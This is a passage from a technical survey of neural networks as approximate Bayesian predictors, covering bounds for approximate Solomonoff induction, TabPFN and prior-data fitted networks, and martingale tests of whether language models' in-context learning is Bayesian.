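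Networks trained only on program outputs transferred to these tasks to a limited extent. Transformers transferred best, but Grau-Moya and colleagues describe even their gain in accuracy as small. On variable-order Markov chains, LSTMs transferred best and did better than uniform guessing, which is a weak baseline, especially since networks trained directly on those chains had matched the exact predictor.

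*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) compared random programs with programs written by a second network. The learner was a transformer with fewer than 25 million parameters, which predicted sequences of up to 4,096 bytes. In one version, programs in a similar language came from a fixed distribution that favours short ones. In the other, the second network wrote the programs and received a reward when learning from their output would push the learner's weights along the line of their recent changes. Cowsik and colleagues had first considered rewarding outputs that were hard to predict, but a program can produce those simply by adding random bytes.

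The learners were tested on text, images, music and other natural data that neither version had trained on, although losses on text and DNA were used to choose the training settings. As computing power increased, loss fell much more slowly with the fixed distribution than with the generator. Learners trained with the fixed distribution also showed little sign of in-context learning on six tasks. Those trained with the generator reached almost 100% accuracy on three of the tasks, including string reversal, after enough examples.

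A search of 164 million programs from the fixed distribution found arithmetic sequences, but no Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic ones. The generator found all of these within 512 rounds of training. Universal coverage therefore helps little in practice with sources that the sampler almost never draws. The generator's distribution kept changing as the learner improved, so the learner had no fixed mixture to converge to.

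### Three parts of the loss

For one task μ, the network's expected loss splits into three parts. Write $-\log\pi$ as $-\log\mu+\log(\mu/M)+\log(M/\pi)$ and take the expectation over sequences from μ:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[-\log\pi]=\underbrace{H(\mu)}_{\text{entropy}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,M)}_{\text{model-class regret}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\log\frac{M}{\pi}\right]}_{\text{approximation}}.$$

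Only the last part depends on the network. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* gives the same split but writes the last part as $\mathrm{KL}(M\,\|\,\pi)$, which takes the expectation under $M$ instead of μ. The two agree after averaging over tasks in proportion to their prior weights, because

$$\sum_\mu w(\mu)\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\log\frac{M}{\pi}\right]=\mathbb{E}_M\!\left[\log\frac{M}{\pi}\right]=\mathrm{KL}(M\,\|\,\pi).$$

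On a single task they can differ widely. Replace $M$ with a mixture of two equally likely coins, whose chances of heads are 0.8 and 0.2. The exact forecast for the first flip is 0.5. If a network forecasts heads with probability 0.6, the values in bits are:

| Task | $\mathbb{E}_\mu[\log(M/\pi)]$ | $\mathrm{KL}(M\,\|\,\pi)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Coin with bias 0.8 | −0.146 | 0.029 |
| Coin with bias 0.2 | 0.205 | 0.029 |
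| Average | 0.029 | 0.029 |

On the 0.8 coin, the network's expected loss is 0.854 bits, lower than the exact mixture's 1 bit. The version with $\mathrm{KL}(M\,\|\,\pi)$ would give the network a loss of 1.029 bits. A KL divergence is never negative, so under that version no network could beat the exact mixture on any task.

### How bad a single task can be

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask what remains of the mixture's guarantees when a network only comes close to it. They assume that the network's total gap, $\mathrm{KL}(\xi\,\|\,\pi)$, is at most η bits. Here ξ can be any mixture over a countable list of sources, including a universal one. For a task with prior weight $w$, they prove that the network's regret satisfies

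$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)\le\frac{e}{e-1}\left(\log_2\frac1w+\frac{\eta}{w}\right).$$

The factor in front is about 1.58. The same bound holds for the total squared error in the next-symbol probabilities, with a factor of about 1.1.

The first term is the familiar bound on the exact mixture's regret. The second arises because η is the network's average error over all training sequences, and a fraction $w$ of them come from this task. If all the error falls on those sequences, their average error is $η/w$.

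Take $w=2^{-20}$, which is roughly the weight of a seven-instruction BrainPhoque program, and η = 0.01 bits. The best networks trained on coins with changing bias had gaps of about this size. The first term is 20 bits, and the second is

$$0.01\times2^{20}\approx10{,}500\text{ bits}.$$

For the second term to be no larger than the first, η would have to be below about 0.00002 bits.

Li and Teng show that the bound is tight up to a constant factor. Their construction worsens the predictions after a prefix that is rare in the mixture but certain to occur in one task. For example, suppose there are $2^{20}$ equally likely sources, and each one prints its own 20-bit label and then zeros forever. The exact predictor loses 20 bits on the label and nothing afterwards. The altered predictor makes the same forecasts, except that after one particular label it gives 0 and 1 equal probability for the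 next 10,485 symbols.

On that source, the altered predictor has 10,485 bits of extra loss. Only one training sequence in 1,048,576 comes from that source, so the expected training loss rises by slightly under 0.01 bits. For the universal mixture, Li and Teng prove that infinitely many tasks have suitable prefixes. The prefixes are labels that no short program can print, so almost all of their probability comes from programs that contain them.

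At practical lengths, a network could fail on more sources. If sequences in the example are 256 symbols long, guessing at all 236 symbols after the label for one source adds only 0.0002 bits to the average loss per sequence. A total gap of 0.01 bits would then allow the network to fail this way on 44 of the 1,048,576 sources.

The construction shows that a network with a small gap can fail after one label. It doesn't show that training usually produces such a network, and a trained network's errors may instead be spread fairly evenly over tasks. A low average loss is compatible with both cases.

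Li and Teng state the bound for infinite sequences, but no computable network has a finite gap from the universal mixture over such sequences. If one did, the bound would put a finite limit on its total loss on Putnam's sequence, where the network loses at least one bit per symbol. Their proof treats each length separately, so the bound still applies to real networks if η is the gap at the length in question.

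### The average over tasks

The network's excess regret is much smaller on average. Weighted by the prior, its expected regret is exactly the mixture's plus $\mathrm{KL}(\xi\,\|\,\pi)$, so the excess is at most η. In the example with labels, the network has 10,485 bits of extra loss on one source and none on the others, for an average of 0.01 bits. For squared error, the average excess is at most $0.69\,\eta$.

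This result does not follow from averaging the single-task bound, because each task would contribute $w\times\eta/w=\eta$. A million tasks would then give a bound of a million times η, and an infinite list would give no finite bound. The single-task bound allows for the whole error falling on one task, which cannot happen for every task at once.

The average result depends on the measure of error and fails for squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities. Li and Teng give the example of a source that prints only 1s with probability 3/4 and only 0s otherwise. The Bayesian probability that the first symbol is 1 is 0.75, but a forecast of 0.9 minimises the average squared Hellinger error. When the exact mixture is not the best predictor by some measure, moving away from it can change the average error by much more than η.

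### When the test tasks have different weights

Li and Teng also cover the range between a single task and the full average. Suppose the test tasks come from a new prior that gives no task more than $C$ times its training weight. Compared with the ideal predictor for the new prior, the network's average squared error is higher by at most

$$(\ln2)\left(\sqrt{\log_2C}+\sqrt{C\eta}\right)^2,$$

which is of order $\log C+C\eta$. Setting $C=1$ gives the average-case result, and $C=1/w$ gives the single-task bound up to a constant.

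For example, suppose a family of tasks makes up 1% of the training distribution and someone tests the network only on that family. Then $C=100$, and with η = 0.01 the limit is about 8.9. For a single task of weight $2^{-20}$, the limit is about 7,900. The limit depends on the family's total weight, so the network can still do well on average across a family of tasks that are each very rare.

This is a reason to add training data for important but rare tasks. If a tenth of all training sequences came from the family, the limit would fall from 8.9 to about 3.2, provided training still achieved the same η on the new mixture. The same calculation applies to fine-tuning a network on new tasks while replaying some of the old data. A larger share of new data lowers the limit for the new tasks and raises it for the old ones.

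Changing the universal machine also changes the prior. If translating programs between two machines takes up to $c$ extra bits, $C$ can be as large as $4^c$. For $c = 100$, that is more than $10^{60}$, and the bound is useless for any realistic η. The bound for an approximate predictor can therefore grow exponentially with $c$, although theorists often treat the choice of machine as unimportant because it changes program lengths by at most a constant.

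### Finite training data and other objectives

All these bounds take η as given. Li and Teng also consider a predictor fitted to a finite set of sequences, and its expected gap can be infinite. Suppose a coin is fair, and a learner must choose between a predictor that gives tails a probability of 1 and one that gives heads a probability of 1/4. With probability $2^{-m}$, all $m$ training flips are tails and the learner chooses the first predictor. That predictor's expected loss is infinite, so the average over possible training sets is infinite too.

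Squared error avoids this problem, since it cannot be infinite on a sequence of fixed length. Li and Teng prove that the contribution of finite data to the squared error shrinks exponentially as the training set grows, but the exponent in their bound contains the square of the probability of the rarest possible sequence. If every sequence of 256 binary symbols is possible, that probability is at most $2^{-256}$. The bound then does not begin to fall until there are more than $10^{150}$ training sequences, so it is uninformative for training sets of ordinary size.

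Two proposed changes to training would protect rare tasks. If the training data come with category labels, the trainer can minimise the largest gap in any category, and the network does not need the labels after training. Without labels, the trainer can raise each sequence's log loss to a power $p$ of at least 2 before averaging, which penalises large losses more heavily. The term $\eta/w$ then becomes $(\eta/w)^{1/p}$, where η is now the excess in the new objective, and the bound gains a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. The minimiser of this objective is generally no longer the Bayesian mixture, so protecting rare tasks this way raises the average log loss somewhat.

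## Prediction on tables of data: TabPFN and its synthetic prior

Filling in a column of a table, such as which patients will return to hospital, is a more common need than predicting the output of random programs. TabPFN is a transformer that makes such predictions for new tables without updating its weights. Its developers trained it on synthetic tables drawn from a prior they designed, so its ideal predictor is the Bayesian predictor for that prior, although its users care about real tables.

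### Training on invented datasets

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, introduced the method, which they call a prior-data fitted network. It is meta-training with datasets in place of sequences:

1. Draw a task from the prior, for example a random function.
2. Generate a dataset from it and hide the labels of some rows.
3. Have the transformer forecast the hidden labels from the labelled rows, and adjust its weights to reduce the log loss.
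4. After many such datasets, fix the weights and give the network a real table.

The method needs only samples from the prior, whereas Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the standard way to draw samples from a posterior, needs a formula proportional to the posterior density. As with sequences, the posterior predictive minimises the expected log loss.

The order of rows in a table usually carries no information, so Müller and colleagues removed the transformer's positional encodings. For numerical targets, the network outputs a histogram, with bins chosen so that a target drawn from the prior is equally likely to fall in each.

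### The comparison with exact Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a prior over functions in which the values at any set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A kernel $\kappa(x,x')$ gives the covariance between the values at two inputs, and usually falls as they move apart. Let $Y$ hold the known outputs, $G$ the covariances between the known inputs, $k_x$ their covariances with a new input $x$, and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. The exact forecast at $x$ is then Gaussian, with

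$$\text{mean}=k_x^\top(G+\sigma^2I)^{-1}Y,\qquad \text{variance}=\kappa(x,x)+\sigma^2-k_x^\top(G+\sigma^2I)^{-1}k_x.$$

Müller and colleagues used a kernel that falls to 0.61 at a distance of 0.6. If the only known output is 1, the exact forecast at that distance has a mean of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 0.80.

They compared the network with this predictor on datasets with five features and up to 2,000 rows, using 1,000 test datasets for each size. The network's log loss was very close to the exact predictor's and got closer with more training. They plot the difference but don't give a number for it. In examples with one feature, the two predictors' means and 95% intervals were almost indistinguishable.

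If the kernel's settings are also unknown, the exact forecast has no formula. Müller and colleagues compared the network with two common approximations, one that fits the single best setting and one that samples settings by MCMC. On data from the prior, the network had the lowest log loss. It was more than 200 times faster than the first method and at least 1,000 times faster than the second. Since log loss and the average amortisation gap differ by a constant, the network also had the smallest average gap, though the size of that gap is unknown.

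They then tried real tables with 30 labelled rows each. A network whose prior consisted of random neural networks had a better average rank than XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. The network took 13 seconds for all the tables, while XGBoost took almost 21 hours, including tuning. They had chosen the prior's settings using six other real datasets, so real data influenced this synthetic prior.

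### Random causal models as a prior

Noah Hollmann and colleagues released the first TabPFN in 2022. Its prior consists largely of structural causal models, which compute each variable from its causes plus noise. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report from the company that now develops the model, describes how its version of the prior generates a table:

1. Choose the numbers of rows and features.
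2. Draw a random graph with arrows from causes to effects and no loops.
3. Draw noise for every variable, fill in the variables that have no causes, then compute the others in order with randomly chosen functions.
4. Select some variables as features and one as the target, and apply final adjustments to the table.

For example, hot weather may increase both ice-cream sales and the number of swimmers. If the table includes sales but not temperature, sales still help predict the number of swimmers, although neither causes the other. A feature can also be an effect of the target. The exact predictor would average over every graph and set of functions that could have produced the labelled rows, but nobody can compute that average.

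The supported table sizes have grown quickly:

| Version | Released | Rows | Features | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 2022 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 |
| TabPFN v2 | 2025 | 10,000 | 500 | 7–11 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | November 2025 | 50,000 | 2,000 | 10–11 |
| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 | 200 | 53–58 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | September 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 |

TabPFN-3 can also take 2,000 features with up to 100,000 rows. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), a review, lists the first TabPFN's prior as a mixture of causal models and random neural networks, and the priors of versions 2, 2.5 and 3 as causal models alone.

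Prior Labs has repeatedly changed the prior to fix weaknesses. TabPFN-2.5 predicted rapidly oscillating functions badly, so Prior Labs improved how the prior generates them. It also added time-ordered tables and tasks in which the test rows come from a different distribution than the labelled rows. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes the latest version, whose prior generates more tables with many features and more with categorical features that take many values. It also generates more tables with grouped rows, where the test rows come from a group absent from the labelled rows, such as a new hospital. The network and its training changed in the same releases, so the overall improvement does not measure the effect of the prior alone.

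### Accuracy against tree-based methods

Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3 beat tuned combinations of each of three leading tree-based methods, including XGBoost, in over 80% of comparisons on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real datasets with up to 100,000 rows. It also did better on 13 datasets with up to a million rows, where the tree-based methods were tuned for eight hours. The most accurate variant of TabPFN-3.5 ranked first among 89 methods on TabArena. Prior Labs reports that this variant had a 96% win rate against the best method that is not a pretrained tabular model, but only 57% against the best pretrained rival.

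These are the developer's figures, and other researchers have found tables on which trees still win. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compared XGBoost with TabPFN-3 and with a version using half the depth. The scores below include two sets of intensive-care records, MIMIC and eICU:

| Dataset | XGBoost | TabPFN-3 | TabPFN-3, half depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.828 | 0.842 | 0.841 |
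| Heart | 0.885 | 0.901 | 0.899 |
| MIMIC | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.789 |
| eICU | 0.792 | 0.759 | 0.760 |

TabPFN-3 leads on the first two datasets by less than the reported spread of the scores, but it trails on the intensive-care records by much more than the spread.

On BeyondArena, a benchmark with harder kinds of data, tuned combinations of feed-forward networks did best on grouped, time-ordered and large tables, ahead of TabPFN-3.5. But Prior Labs found that TabPFN-3.5 matched the best competitors on grouped and time-ordered tables with up to 100,000 rows, so part of its weakness on those kinds of data comes from table size.

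### A wrong network or a wrong prior

Two errors can cause a poor forecast on a real table. The network may not match the posterior predictive of its synthetic prior, or that posterior predictive may itself be poor because tables drawn from the prior do not resemble the real one.

Suppose a museum charges full price up to age 64 and a reduced price from 65, coded as +1 and −1. The labelled data are a 60-year-old who paid +1 and a 70-year-old who paid −1, and we want to predict the price for a 64-year-old. Under a Gaussian process prior that favours smooth changes with age over about ten years, with noise variance 0.01, the exact forecast has a mean of 0.22 and a standard deviation of 0.21. The true price, +1, is more than three standard deviations from that mean. A decision tree that splits halfway between the two known ages would forecast +1.

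Now consider two networks that forecast the same spread but slightly different means:

| Predictor | Mean forecast | Amortisation gap (nats) | Log loss on the true price (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior predictive | 0.22 | 0 | 6.3 |
| Network A | 0.30 | 0.08 | 4.9 |
| Network B | 0.14 | 0.07 | 7.7 |

Almost all of the loss comes from the prior. The networks have similar gaps, but A's error moves its prediction towards the true price, while B's moves its prediction away. Network A therefore scores better than the exact predictor on this row, and someone who knew only the scores might conclude that A approximates Bayesian inference better than B does.

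A benchmark score on real tables combines both errors with noise that no predictor could remove. Comparing scores can show which method predicts better, but not which error is responsible. A high or low score therefore doesn't establish whether the network matches its posterior predictive.

Tests on fresh synthetic tables isolate the first error. For a Gaussian process, the gap can be measured by comparing the network with the exact predictor. No exact predictor is available for TabPFN's prior, but a larger network can provide a lower bound. If its log loss on synthetic tables is 0.05 nats lower than the smaller network's, the smaller network's gap is at least 0.05 nats. If the larger network then does no better on real tables, the prior is more likely to be what limits performance there.

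Existing evidence suggests that the prior matters, although it does not cleanly separate errors due to the prior from approximation errors. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports that additional training on real tables improved accuracy further. This would be expected if real tables differ from the synthetic ones, but the training could also have corrected approximation errors on tables like the real ones. The half-depth result is also weak evidence that the prior matters, because if removing half the layers changes so little, a shortage of layers is unlikely to explain why the model loses to XGBoost.

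Developers also disagree about the best prior. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes a competing model, Mitra, whose prior adds collections of decision trees to causal models. This prior would give more weight to abrupt changes like the one in the museum's price.

### Which errors more rows remove

The first TabPFN was trained on tables with up to 1,023 labelled rows, but its predictions kept improving on larger tables. *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) examines why.

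Under fairly general conditions, the exact posterior predictive improves as rows accumulate, approaching the source in the prior's range with the smallest KL divergence from the true one. For example, if the prior contains only coins with biases 0.2 and 0.7, and the test coin has bias 0.6, the forecast approaches 0.7. When the prior is well-specified, the forecast approaches the truth. But training doesn't force a network to match the posterior predictive on tables larger than those it was trained on, so this result can't explain the network's improvement on them.

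Nagler instead treats the trained network as a fixed statistical procedure and splits its error into variance and bias. Variance is the part that depends on which rows happened to be in the table. Bias is the difference between the forecast averaged over all tables of that size and the true probability.

Variance vanishes as the number of rows $n$ grows, provided each row's influence falls quickly enough. If replacing one row changes the forecast by at most a multiple of $n^{-\alpha}$, the forecast typically lies within about $n^{1/2-\alpha}$ of its average. This distance shrinks to zero if $\alpha$ exceeds 1/2. In a one-layer transformer with bounded inputs and weights, attention gives each row a share of order $1/n$, so $\alpha$ is 1 and the typical deviation falls as $1/\sqrt n$, however the model was trained.

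Nagler proved that if a procedure with this fading sensitivity has vanishing bias for a rich enough class of sources, then in the limit its forecast depends only on rows close to the query. Attention with fixed weights can give more attention to similar rows, but it always gives some to distant ones.

A simpler predictor illustrates the difference. Let $x$ be uniform between −1 and 1, let label 1 have probability $x^2$, and suppose the predictor forecasts this probability at $x=0$ by averaging the labels of all rows within 0.6. The true probability is 0, but the average forecast is 0.12. The forecast's standard deviation is about 0.04 with 100 rows and about 0.004 with 10,000, so more data reduces the spread around 0.12 without moving the average toward 0. If the window's half-width instead shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/5}$, it falls from 0.6 at 100 rows to 0.24 at 10,000, and the average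 forecast falls to 0.02.

Nagler tested the first TabPFN on 500 simulated datasets with five features, where the probability of label 1 followed a sine wave. Variance fell as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of rows. Squared bias fell until about 1,000 rows, roughly the largest dataset size used in training, and then levelled off. When Nagler gave the network only the rows nearest to each query, bias kept falling beyond that point, though variance was slightly higher.

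Better accuracy on larger tables is therefore weak evidence that a network still follows its posterior predictive, since falling variance alone can improve accuracy. The remaining bias doesn't reliably measure how far the network departs from that predictive either, because nobody knows how much of the bias the exact predictor for TabPFN's prior would share. Later versions also differ from the network Nagler analyzed. TabPFN-3 rescales its attention based on the number of rows, which could let it concentrate on rows with features similar to those of the row being predicted as tables grow.

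### From means to whole distributions

The linear regression experiments trained transformers with squared error, so they tested only the mean of the forecast. A prior-data fitted network has to get the whole distribution right. *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) shows how a transformer could do this for Gaussian processes.

Both the exact mean and the exact variance require solving a system of linear equations, which their construction does by repeated correction, one step per layer. Take a single row with $\kappa=1$, output 0.5 and noise variance 0.25, and forecast at the same input. The exact mean is $0.5/1.25=0.4$. Starting from $u=0$, each layer applies

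$$u\leftarrow u+\eta\,\big(0.5-1.25\,u\big).$$

With step size $\eta=0.5$, the estimates are 0.25, 0.344 and 0.379, and each layer multiplies the error by 0.375. The same layers calculate the variance in parallel. A small feed-forward network then turns the mean and variance into probabilities for the bars of a histogram.

Kang and colleagues proved that the total variation distance from the exact forecast is at most a constant times

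$$e^{-(1-\rho)L}+\delta+\frac1C+\varepsilon_{\text{tail}}.$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, ρ is the factor by which each layer shrinks the error, δ is the error of the feed-forward network, $C$ is the number of bars in the histogram, and $\varepsilon_{\text{tail}}$ is the probability outside the histogram's range. In experiments with transformers of 2 to 32 layers and 16 to 256 bars, the distance fell as either number grew.

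The construction also explains one way a network can fail on larger tables. With four copies of the row above, the correction becomes $\eta\,(2-4.25\,u)$, and at the old step size of 0.5 the error grows by a factor of 1.125 per layer. Dividing the correction by the number of rows restores convergence. Attention that normalises its weights to sum to one, such as softmax attention, does this kind of division. In the experiments, networks were trained on tables of 64 to 128 rows and tested on tables of 40 to 200. Outside the training range, errors were sharply higher without normalisation and stable with it.

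Normalisation does not remove the need for depth. For a common smooth kernel, the equations become harder to solve as rows are added, and Kang and colleagues prove that a depth proportional to the number of rows is sufficient. Tests on up to 1,024 rows fitted this pattern: error grew with table size at a fixed depth, while deeper networks, and those trained on a wider range of sizes, gave 90% intervals with better coverage and width. Halving TabPFN-3's depth reduced its performance only slightly, but this does not contradict the pattern, since small changes in the forecast distribution may not show up in a score on real tables.

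Kang and colleagues stress that they prove such weights exist but do not prove that ordinary training finds them. The networks they trained also kept part of the construction's structure, so these networks started with an advantage over an unrestricted transformer.

Other researchers have used similar networks to estimate the posterior over a model's parameters. Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?*, generated posterior samples for several common statistical models, and on real datasets the samples were similar in quality to those from MCMC and other standard methods. *Fitting Bayesian stable isotope mixing models in under a second* (2026) applies prior-data fitted networks to models that estimate what animals ate from isotopes in their tissues. The networks give the posterior for each diet proportion as a 1,000-bar histogram,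 so it can have several peaks. In such applications scientists choose the statistical model, so the only goal is to match its posterior, whereas TabPFN's users want accurate predictions and don't need a particular prior.

### Network size, training tasks and optimisation in one bound

Li and Yang (2026), in *Learning to Infer*, include a term for imperfect optimisation, which Wakayama and Suzuki's bound lacked. Their network, which is not a transformer, averages learned features of the observations to form a first estimate. It then uses the observations again to correct the estimate, with the same weights for every correction.

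In their first problem, the network estimates the parameters of a statistical model from $n$ observations. Training on squared error makes the posterior mean the ideal output. Li and Yang compare the trained network with the maximum likelihood estimate, the parameter value under which the data are most probable. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they bound the average squared distance between the two by

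$$\frac{W}{M}+\varepsilon^2+\frac1{n^2}+\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}.$$

$W$ is the number of distinct weights, $M$ is the number of training tasks, and ε is how accurately a network of this size can approximate the necessary functions. The third term is the difference between the posterior mean and the maximum likelihood estimate. The last term is the amount by which the trained network's loss on the $M$ tasks exceeds the lowest possible loss on them.

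The maximum likelihood estimate has a squared error of order $1/n$, so the network is as accurate in the limit if every term shrinks faster than $1/n$. A smaller ε requires more weights, and more weights require more tasks. For a model with one parameter, one number per observation and the least smoothness the theorem allows, 100 times as many observations require about 10 times as many weights and 1,000 times as many tasks, ignoring logarithms. Generic bounds that treat the whole dataset as one long input grow exponentially with $n$.

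The second problem is closer to prediction under log loss. The network outputs a probability for each of several candidate models, and the ideal output is their posterior probabilities. Li and Yang bound the average KL divergence, which is the amortisation gap here, by similar terms for weights, tasks and optimisation, plus a remainder of roughly $1/\sqrt n$ and a term for tasks in which two candidate models are hard to tell apart. A larger network or more training cannot reduce the last two terms, because the proof compares the network with a classical approximation to the posterior probabilities. So even if the gap vanishes at a fixed number of observations, the bound can't show it.

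Li and Yang take the optimisation error as given and do not prove that gradient descent makes it small. Their guarantees for trained networks also hold only on average over the task distribution.

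## Large language models: testing for Bayesian behaviour when the prior is unknown

TabPFN's developers wrote the program that samples from its prior, so they can always generate new test tables. Nobody has such a program for internet text. The hidden source of a document might include its author, topic, purpose and format, and no one can list all the possibilities or say how common each is. Researchers therefore cannot measure a language model's amortisation gap on ordinary text. Instead, they have analysed simplified models of text and tested for properties that every Bayesian predictor has, whatever its prior.

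### Text as a mixture of hidden Markov models

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) assumes that each pretraining document comes from a hidden Markov model whose transition probabilities depend on a hidden "concept". One concept might be the short biography, in which a name is usually followed by a nationality and then an occupation. To predict a document well, a model has to infer the document's concept.

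A prompt made of examples is a different kind of sequence. It might state that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then stop after "Marie Curie was". Biographies rarely jump from a nationality to someone else's name, so the whole prompt is very improbable under the pretraining distribution. Xie and colleagues asked whether the exact predictor would infer the right concept anyway. They assumed that:

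- the language model reproduces the pretraining distribution exactly;
- the prior includes the prompt's concept, so it is well-specified;
- a delimiter, such as a line break, separates the examples and is not much more likely under one concept than another;
- each example starts much as text after a delimiter would under the prompt's concept;
- under that concept, any hidden state can follow any other and every symbol can occur.

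Each example then provides evidence for the right concept, and the unnatural jumps between examples can offset only a limited amount of it. Xie and colleagues proved that if the evidence per example exceeds this limit for every rival concept, the predictor's most probable answer becomes the best possible one as examples accumulate. For instance, if each example provides 0.8 nats of evidence on average for the right concept over a rival, and the jumps offset at most 0.3 nats, the odds grow by a factor of at least $e^{0.5}$ per example, or about 22,000 over 20 examples. If some concepts are too similar for this condition to hold, the error still falls as the examples get longer.

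The theorem describes the exact predictor, but a trained network may fail on such improbable prompts, as the counterexample by Reizinger and colleagues showed. The experiments by Xie and colleagues on small synthetic datasets also suggest that the training loss does not fully determine this behaviour. Transformers and LSTMs learned from examples, but larger models did so better even at the same pretraining loss. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) adds that the theorem does not show that arbitrary natural-language prompts lead to Bayesian inference.

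### A test that works for any prior

A sequence is exchangeable if reordering it never changes its probability. Flips of a coin with a fixed but unknown bias are exchangeable under any prior. Bruno de Finetti proved the converse, that every infinite exchangeable sequence of flips is distributed like flips of a coin whose bias was drawn from some prior. A predictor for such flips is therefore Bayesian, for some prior, exactly when the sequences it generates are exchangeable.

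Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of exchangeability called the martingale property. If a predictor generates the next flip itself and then updates on it, its forecast should stay the same on average. Under a uniform prior, the forecast after three heads in four flips is 4/6. Another head would raise it to 5/7, and a tail would lower it to 4/7. The expected new forecast is

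$$\tfrac46\cdot\tfrac57+\tfrac26\cdot\tfrac47=\tfrac{28}{42}=\tfrac46.$$

A generated flip contains no new information about the coin, so it gives no reason to expect the forecast to rise or fall. This is true even if the prior strongly favours heads, so a wrong prior over fixed coins cannot explain a failure on this test.

### Language models continuing a sequence

Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, on some tasks, GPT-4. They told each model that the data were independent draws from one distribution and listed the values so far. The model then generated more values, 200 times per setting for coins and Gaussian numbers and 80 times for patient records. The researchers compared the average of the first half of each continuation with that of the second half. They also tested whether the relationship between a value and later values depended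 on how far apart they were. For both checks, they calculated the range of results that an exact Bayesian predictor would produce by chance.

| Task | Values given | Values generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin with bias 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 | 50 | 25 | Mostly within the range, with GPT-4 the main exception |
| Same coins | 50 | 100 | More frequent violations |
| Gaussian with mean −1 | 100 | 50 | Clear violations by every model except GPT-3.5 |

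The results were similar for coins with 20 and 100 initial flips. On invented patient records that listed fever and a diagnosis, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated from the Bayesian range.

GPT-3.5 passed the Gaussian test but did not behave like a Bayesian predictor. The prompt gave the noise variance as 1, and uncertainty about the mean can only increase the variance of a forecast, so a Bayesian forecast would have a variance of at least 1. The model's values had a variance of about 0.71. Falck and colleagues concluded that they had falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning in language models is Bayesian.

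### Whether approximation explains the failures

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* replies that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only at the optimum of training, and that finite networks approximate it. This is correct, but without an estimate of how large the approximation error should be, one could attribute any failure to it.

Falck and colleagues had partly allowed for this. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each step, it makes at least one error in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step ones. The failures on long continuations are therefore weak evidence against an approximately Bayesian predictor. The Gaussian results and GPT-4's failures on short sequences of coin flips are stronger evidence.

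Falck and colleagues also fine-tuned the smaller GPT-3 on 10,000 sequences of coin flips, with each coin's bias drawn from a uniform distribution. The fine-tuned model satisfied the martingale property more closely but still failed some checks. This fits the view that more training on the relevant distribution brings a network closer to the exact predictor.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, found a milder failure on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in its context. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. A stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. Fine-tuning with a penalty for drift reduced the drift without lowering accuracy.

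### Why a Bayesian predictor of text can fail

Another reply is that text is not exchangeable, so even an exact predictor of text can fail the martingale test. Suppose a source of heads and tails is known to repeat its last symbol with probability 0.8. After heads, the exact forecast for heads is 0.8. If the predictor generates the next symbol and updates on it, its expected forecast for heads on the following symbol is $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$. The test requires this to equal 0.8, so the predictor fails even though its forecasts are exact.

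Falck and colleagues stated in their prompts that the draws were independent, which weakens this reply. A predictor for internet text might still give some weight to the possibility that a person made up the flips and perhaps avoided long runs. Falck and colleagues argue that any predictor that learns efficiently from independent examples should more or less recognise that the examples are independent. That seems right for long prompts, where evidence against made-up flips would build up. The reply could explain small violations, but it is harder to see how it explains a variance well below the one stated in the prompt.

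Some other sources have their own equivalents of exchangeability. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) uses one for Markov chains, in which two sequences have the same probability if they start with the same symbol and contain the same transitions equally often. For example, 0010 and 0100 have the same probability.

Aswadi and colleagues also recover the prior a network has learned by letting it generate many long sequences from an empty prompt and recording the frequency of heads in each. For a transformer trained on coins with uniformly distributed bias, these frequencies were close to uniform. When the sequences began with 5 heads and 27 tails, the frequencies were close to the exact posterior. The frequencies reveal more about the prior than a single forecast does, since a uniform prior and an equal mixture of coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8 both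 give heads a probability of 0.5 on the first flip. But the method relies on the network generating exchangeable or Markov exchangeable sequences, so it may not give a meaningful prior for a language model that fails the martingale test.

### What sensitivity to order costs

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models violate exchangeability and ask how much log loss this adds. Let $b$ be the exact forecast from a set of examples, $q_g$ the model's forecast when it reads them in order $g$, and $\bar q$ the average of its forecasts over all orders. They show that

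$$\mathbb{E}_g\,\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q_g)=\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J,$$

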